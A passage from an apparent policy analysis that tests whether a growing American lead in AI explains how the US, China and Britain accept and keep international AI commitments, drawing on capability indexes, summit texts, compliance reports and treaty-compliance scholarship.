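The trade truce between the United States and China is a test of this argument. China agreed to ease supplies of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Washington complains that it has not done so, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The two sides still extended the truce to 10 January 2027, and China kept some of its export controls suspended. The ability to retaliate seems to have preserved the deal but, if Washington's complaint is correct, did not ensure that China kept every part of it.

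A country also has to notice a breach before it can retaliate. American companies know whether their rare earths have arrived, but the United States can't tell whether a Chinese officer considered a machine's recommendation for ten minutes or approved it in two seconds, and China can't observe American officers either. Even if one side discovered a breach, it would gain little from taking humans out of its own decisions in response. Each country's main reason to keep the Shenzhen understanding is its own interest in controlling its weapons.

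The incident channel suits a two-party deal better. Hidden incidents sometimes come to light, because the victim of a break-in may trace it. If one government found that the other had kept quiet, it could stop sharing its own warnings, and both would lose something useful. Each side therefore has a reason to report honestly, provided they first agree on what they have to report.

The two sides can also honestly disagree about what an unwritten promise covers. If a Chinese drone swarm chose its own targets, Washington could cite Bessent's broad rule, and Beijing could reply that Xi had only spoken of human control in general, with no text to settle the matter. A vague oral understanding may have been all the two leaders could reach in an hour, and it could lead to something firmer, but until then it is closer to a shared opinion than to a commitment.

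Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. AI regulation is on their agenda, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de. The article also reports that China will require export licences for some robots from 29 December and may soon restrict certain AI products. These could be the countermeasures that China threatened over chips, although the article does not link the two.

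Sun Chenghao, a security specialist at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that success would depend on turning the leaders' earlier agreements into working arrangements. For the incident channel, that means naming the officials who will staff it and agreeing on which events they must report. For the Shenzhen understanding, the two governments would first have to publish the same wording.

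## Does a growing lead explain how these states behaved?

The hypothesis is that the further ahead a state is in AI, the less willing it is to accept limits on its AI and the less likely it is to keep to those it has accepted. The reasoning is that limits would require the leader's companies to delay their models or open them to inspectors, while a rival that is behind has less to give up in return.

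If a growing lead explains how these states behaved, the leading state should accept fewer limits than the states behind it, and a state should become less cooperative as its lead grows. Testing either prediction requires a measure of the American lead over China, and the available measures give conflicting results.

### Has the American lead grown since 2023?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The data run to December 2025.

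The American government's own testers reached a similar figure. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. It used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them, it adapted a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. The chance that a model solves a task is

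p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that converts the difference into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800, so the American model had about 12 times the odds of solving a given task.

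The gap depended heavily on the test. The two models tied at 96% on one mathematics competition. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, and CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance. But the US government has told CAISI to track the competition with China, so it isn't neutral.

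The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* makes that criticism. It reads CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, and cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. The two findings may be compatible, because a constant delay can produce a growing difference in performance if progress speeds up. If China is always six months behind, the gap is 5 points when the best American model gains 10 points a year, and 10 points when it gains 20.

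Epoch's scores are weak evidence of such growth. In July 2025, Alibaba's best Qwen model scored 145 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 147. By December, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was at 154, while DeepSeek's newest model scored 145. However, each score has a margin of error of several points, and the gap depends heavily on the dates compared, because OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150, only two weeks after the Qwen model.

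Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found almost no gap between American and Chinese models. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), the index found that they had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%. This contradicts Epoch's finding that the frontier was American throughout.

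The United States was further ahead in resources. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford counted 50 top American models to China's 30, and $285.9 billion of private American investment. Money and the number of models contribute to a lead, but they do not measure the gap between the best models.

The argument resumed in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01 (2026), reports that a day later the model ranked third on an independent index, behind two American models. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, it beat one of those two on 19 and the other on 12. The independent ranking deserves more weight, given the difference between DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's.

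Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This compares open models with closed ones, whichever country they come from. The American company OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps Qwen3-Max closed. People sometimes mistake the four-month gap for the gap between countries because many leading open models are Chinese.

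The gap in computing power looks much larger. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 500 trillion trillion calculations to train Grok 4 in 2025, and that Alibaba used about 15 trillion trillion for Qwen3-Max, or one thirty-third as many. The Qwen3-Max figure is below Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released two and a half years earlier. Epoch labels its Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max figures speculative. More computing power also doesn't guarantee a better model, since GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with roughly an eighth of the estimated training computation.

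Most of these measures put the United States ahead by about seven or eight months. None clearly shows that this lead has grown since 2023, although the gap in performance may have widened since mid-2025. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because a lead that stayed about the same can't easily explain a large change in behaviour.

### Did American conduct change when the lead did?

The table sets the main changes in American conduct beside the nearest measure of the lead.

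| Date | Measure of the American lead | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | Ahead throughout, according to Epoch | Accepted all six multilateral texts |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 briefly level, according to Stanford | Refused the Paris declaration |
| December 2025 | About nine points ahead on Epoch's index | Voted against three UN resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons |
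| February and March 2026 | 2.7% ahead, according to Stanford | Endorsed the New Delhi declaration, refused the A Coruña text |
| April and May 2026 | About eight months ahead, according to CAISI | Agreed to hold talks with China |
| July to September 2026 | Kimi K3 third on an independent index | Agreed to an incident channel with China |

The timing of the Paris refusal is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The United States refused a general AI declaration for the first time in the same month that, according to Stanford, a Chinese model caught up. A defender could reply that governments act on the lead they think they have. Vance told the Paris summit that the United States was the leader in AI, and he may have believed the lead was secure. But if any confident speech counts as evidence of a growing lead, the hypothesis becomes very hard to disprove.

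A shrinking lead may also make a state less cooperative, because slowing down would put the rest of its lead at risk. That would fit the Paris refusal, but it fits the September 2026 agreement with China less well, since Moonshot had released Kimi K3 two months earlier.

### How much can a count of texts prove?

The United States accepted all six multilateral texts from before January 2025. It has accepted one of the three since then and refused the other two.

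| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | 6 | 0 |
| After January 2025 | 1 | 2 |

Both refusals fall among the last three of the nine texts. This looks like a clear change, but with so few texts it could easily be chance. Two refusals can be placed among nine texts in 36 ways, and three of those put both among the last three. If the refusals had fallen at random, this pattern would appear one time in 12.

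The result also depends on what counts as a text. Including the two understandings with China from September and November 2026 gives the later group three acceptances and two refusals, and raises the probability to about 18%. If the seven UN votes on autonomous weapons and military AI are added to the original nine texts instead, all six refusals come after January 2025, and the probability falls to about one in 1,100. But that figure treats each vote as a separate decision, and the four votes against may all follow from one decision to oppose UN work on military AI.

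The UN votes leave little doubt that something changed, but they don't show why. A new US president took office in January 2025, and his arrival would explain even a perfect split between the votes before and after that date as well as any change in the lead would.

### What else could explain the change?

If the change of government was the cause, American conduct should have shifted abruptly and on subjects unrelated to AI, and it did. In 2025, the United States also reversed its position at the UN on an arms race in space and on the nuclear test-ban treaty. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) scored 21 members of the G20, a group of large economies, on 13 promises from November 2024, none of them about AI. The United States came last at 27%, while China scored 77% and Britain 88%. Biden had made the promises, but Trump was president for most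 of the period the report covered. A lead in AI is unlikely to explain American failures on biodiversity or disaster relief.

But Trump's return can't explain everything, because his first administration accepted commitments that his second would probably reject. At the 2018 summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies and the EU, leaders made 24 commitments on AI. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) counts 21 that dealt with risks and eight that promoted gender equality. Kirton describes Trump as "fully on board", although Trump withdrew support for the summit's main communiqué soon after leaving.

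The content of the texts explains some of the variation within Trump's second term. In June 2025, four months after he and the British government refused the Paris declaration, both accepted a G7 statement called "AI for Prosperity". Kirton counts 47 commitments in it, only eight of which recognised any risks. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* notes that leaders barely discussed governing the most advanced models. The same governments made both decisions, and the American lead can't have changed much in four months, so the main difference was the text.

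The refusal at A Coruña is much harder to explain by the text's content, because the text repeated many measures from the United States' own declaration. The forum probably mattered too.

Another explanation is that relations between the United States and its allies had worsened. Horowitz and Kahn argue that countries unsure of their standing with the United States find it hard to endorse statements that the great powers might oppose. This helps explain why the number of REAIM endorsers fell from about 60 to 35, which an American lead can't explain directly. It also fits the two American refusals, since France and Spain hosted those summits. But the United States joined France, Germany, Italy and the EU in supporting the 2025 G7 statement, so it was still willing to agree with Europeans on AI when it liked the text.

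These explanations can all be partly true. A new government rejected some content and some forums because its views were different, and poor relations with Europe made refusing easier. None of these explanations depends on the size of the American lead.

### What do Britain and China add?

Britain is the simplest test of the first prediction, since it has no lead to protect. It accepted eight of the nine multilateral texts, and the United States accepted seven. That difference fits the hypothesis, but it is only one text, the A Coruña declaration. Like the United States, Britain refused the Paris declaration, and its position in AI can't explain why. A wish to follow its ally, or dislike of that particular text, explains the refusal better.

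China's behaviour is harder to explain this way. It accepted only four of the nine texts, although it trails the United States on nearly every measure. It was not allowed to sign one of the other five, the Council of Europe's convention, and the organisers may not have asked it to endorse some of the rest. But China took part in the Seoul and A Coruña summits on military AI and declined to endorse either text. If lagging states are more willing to accept limits, China should have been more willing than the United States to endorse both.

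A related theory is that a lagging state wants to restrain the leader. If so, China should support rules that mainly affect American companies and resist rules that limit its own forces. China's record fits this prediction fairly well. It endorsed the Paris declaration, with its warning about market concentration, and has abstained every year in votes on autonomous weapons.

Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology at Brookings, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI throughout the economy and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks. The Chinese military and security agencies had long wanted to use AI too. If he is right, China would give up less than the United States by accepting limits on the most advanced models, but could give up just as much by accepting limits on military AI. That would explain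 why its civilian and military positions differ, whatever the size of the gap between the two countries.

The theory still can't predict whether China will endorse or refuse a given text. Most of the texts would apply equally to both states, and equal limits can leave the lagging state permanently behind. China might therefore refuse a text to keep its chance of catching up, or endorse one to slow the leader down.

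### Could a lead make a state more willing to talk?

Chan has also suggested that a lead can make a government more cooperative. Before the Shenzhen meeting, he told AFP that Trump's confidence that the US is ahead of China gives him "more leeway" to approve talks on AI, according to The Straits Times. A president who thinks he is winning can meet his rival without looking weak, and he may worry less that the rival will use the talks to catch up.

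The recent timing is consistent with a growing lead making the United States more willing to talk. It agreed to resume official talks in May 2026, the same month that CAISI published its estimate of an eight-month lead, and agreed to the incident channel in September. But the Biden administration also held talks in May 2024, when the United States was ahead too, so a lead may allow talks without causing them. Trump's wish for a trade deal could also explain why he wanted to meet Xi, and no one has measured his confidence separately from that wish.

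Chan's suggestion is about discussions, and he doubts that an arms control treaty is likely, so his view is compatible with a leading state talking more while still refusing real limits. The incident channel fits this pattern, because a government can share warnings about accidents without slowing its companies.

A change in the lead would be a better test. If a Chinese model clearly overtook the American ones and the United States then stopped the talks, that would support Chan's explanation. If the United States instead became more willing to accept limits on frontier models, that would support the original hypothesis.

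### Do high compliance scores show that commitments work?

The hypothesis also concerns whether states keep the limits they have accepted. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto publishes the most systematic compliance scores. For each promise the group selects, its analysts give a member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for no compliance or for acting against the promise. They convert an average score S into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1), so partial compliance counts as 50%.

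Kirton reports an average score of 92% for G7 promises on AI, against 78% for G7 promises on all subjects, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. But the 92% is based on four promises. Adding scores for three more from reports by the group's analysts brings the average to 91%.

| Year of summit | AI promise | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Training and reskilling workers | 75% |
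| 2019 | Sharing research and best practices | 100% |
| 2021 | Rallying partners around a shared approach to AI | 94% |
| 2023 | One promise on AI | 100% |
| 2024 | Making AI foster equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| 2025 | Helping small firms adopt AI | 88% |
| 2025 | Using AI in energy systems | 88% |

The scores cover seven of more than 100 promises on AI, and most of the seven concern jobs, adoption or working together. None commits a state to testing a frontier model or holding one back, so the scores are almost no evidence of whether a leading state keeps limits on its AI.

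G7 compliance scores don't show the United States to be unusually unreliable on AI. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave it full marks for AI in energy and half marks for AI in small firms, while Britain had the reverse. Across all 20 promises in that report, the United States and France each scored 73%, and Britain scored 90%. *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 summit, ranks members on 22 digital promises. Britain comes first, and the United States, France and Germany are tied behind the EU and Canada. France and Germany do not lead in AI, so their tie with the United States suggests that something other than a lead explains these scores.

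The scoring rules make high marks easy to earn. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) required four "strong actions" for full compliance with the promise on equal opportunities at work. Funding research or leading an international summit could count as one. Analysts gave the United States full marks although Trump had revoked Biden's executive order during the period, because they decided that other programmes outweighed the revocation. Most of the actions they listed came from the Biden administration, which had since left office.

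The G20 results distinguish even less between states. In 2023, G20 leaders promised to promote cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, gave all 20 members 100%, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia. A verbal affirmation could count toward the score, so it is hard to see how any large government could have failed. The assessment also ended in October 2024, before the United States began to oppose such discussions at the UN.

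Political scientists described this problem long before there were AI summits. In the early 1990s, several researchers found that states usually complied with international agreements, even with little enforcement. They concluded that failures to comply came mostly from vague wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and that states should respond with help and discussion instead of punishment.

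Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states often comply with their agreements but disputed what this meant. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She counts the mistakes at 15 of its concerts and at 15 in a rival district that made no cuts, finds about equally few in both, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. In the same way, states may comply so often because they choose agreements that require little.

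Downs and colleagues therefore look at an agreement's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what a state would have done, so they suggest estimating this from its conduct at the time of the agreement or the trend up to then.

They illustrate the importance of depth with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. Each would gain if both cut their tariffs, but would gain more by cheating while the other complied. Suppose the only penalty is that both return to high tariffs for a while. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a penalty of two periods to deter cheating. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the penalty has to be longer. In their example, even a permanent return to high tariffs can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

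Most of the AI texts are shallow by this standard. The American declaration on military AI restated policies the United States already had, and Britain was already building its safety institute when it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. A deep promise might require a company to delay its best model for six months or let a rival's inspectors examine it. The temptation to cheat would then be much greater, and none of the AI texts sets a penalty for it.

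The model is about agreements in which each side gains by cheating, so it applies less well to the network of safety institutes. A state that shares testing methods learns from the others, so it has little reason to cheat, and its cooperation could be useful even without penalties. Downs and colleagues argue that success with shallow agreements is poor evidence that states would keep deeper ones, not that shallow agreements are bad.

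The United States also dropped its commitment to support the International AI Safety Report, which would have required very little, so states don't always keep even shallow commitments. The earlier researchers' explanations fit the lapse in official talks with China somewhat better, since the change of government is a more likely cause than deliberate cheating.

### Would the states have acted the same way without promising?

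von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined a related problem with a different kind of treaty obligation. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, members agree not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. Earlier research by Beth Simmons had looked at how far states complied after accepting it. Von Stein asked whether they complied because of the commitment, or because of the conditions that had led them to accept it.

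Suppose ten governments that favour free trade have already lifted their restrictions and then accept the article, while ten that prefer restrictions stay out. The members will behave much better than the non-members, even if accepting the article changed nothing. The treaty will have screened the states, separating those that wanted to comply from those that didn't, without constraining any of them. A researcher can adjust for differences such as wealth, but a government's private intentions are harder to observe. Von Stein argued that a fair test has to allow for those intentions too.

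Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. States that already favour a policy may be more likely to join, and joining may then make the policy harder to abandon. Evidence of screening therefore doesn't rule out constraint. Simmons and Hopkins also criticised von Stein's statistical method, partly because it relied on strong assumptions about how the data were distributed.

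For AI, the evidence of screening is fairly strong. The three states mostly accepted promises that matched what they were already doing or wanted, and China set up a body like a safety institute without endorsing the Seoul text that supported such bodies. But a statistical test like von Stein's would need many more states and years. The reply from Simmons and Hopkins is also difficult to test, because it concerns binding treaties and the only treaty here is not in force for any of the three.

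The change of president in 2025 comes closest to testing whether the promises constrained a government, because Trump's government inherited promises it had not chosen. If those promises constrained it, it should have kept some it disliked. It kept the testing institute and stayed in the international network, but both were useful to its own policy. It withheld support from the safety report and apparently let meetings under the military declaration stop, and neither decision brought any known penalty.

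The best candidate for a commitment that has constrained one of these states is the American signature on the Council of Europe's convention, which the administration has not withdrawn despite rejecting global governance of AI. But leaving the signature in place requires almost nothing of the administration. It would be stronger evidence if a government had delayed a model or a weapon because its predecessor had promised to, and none of the three states has publicly done that.
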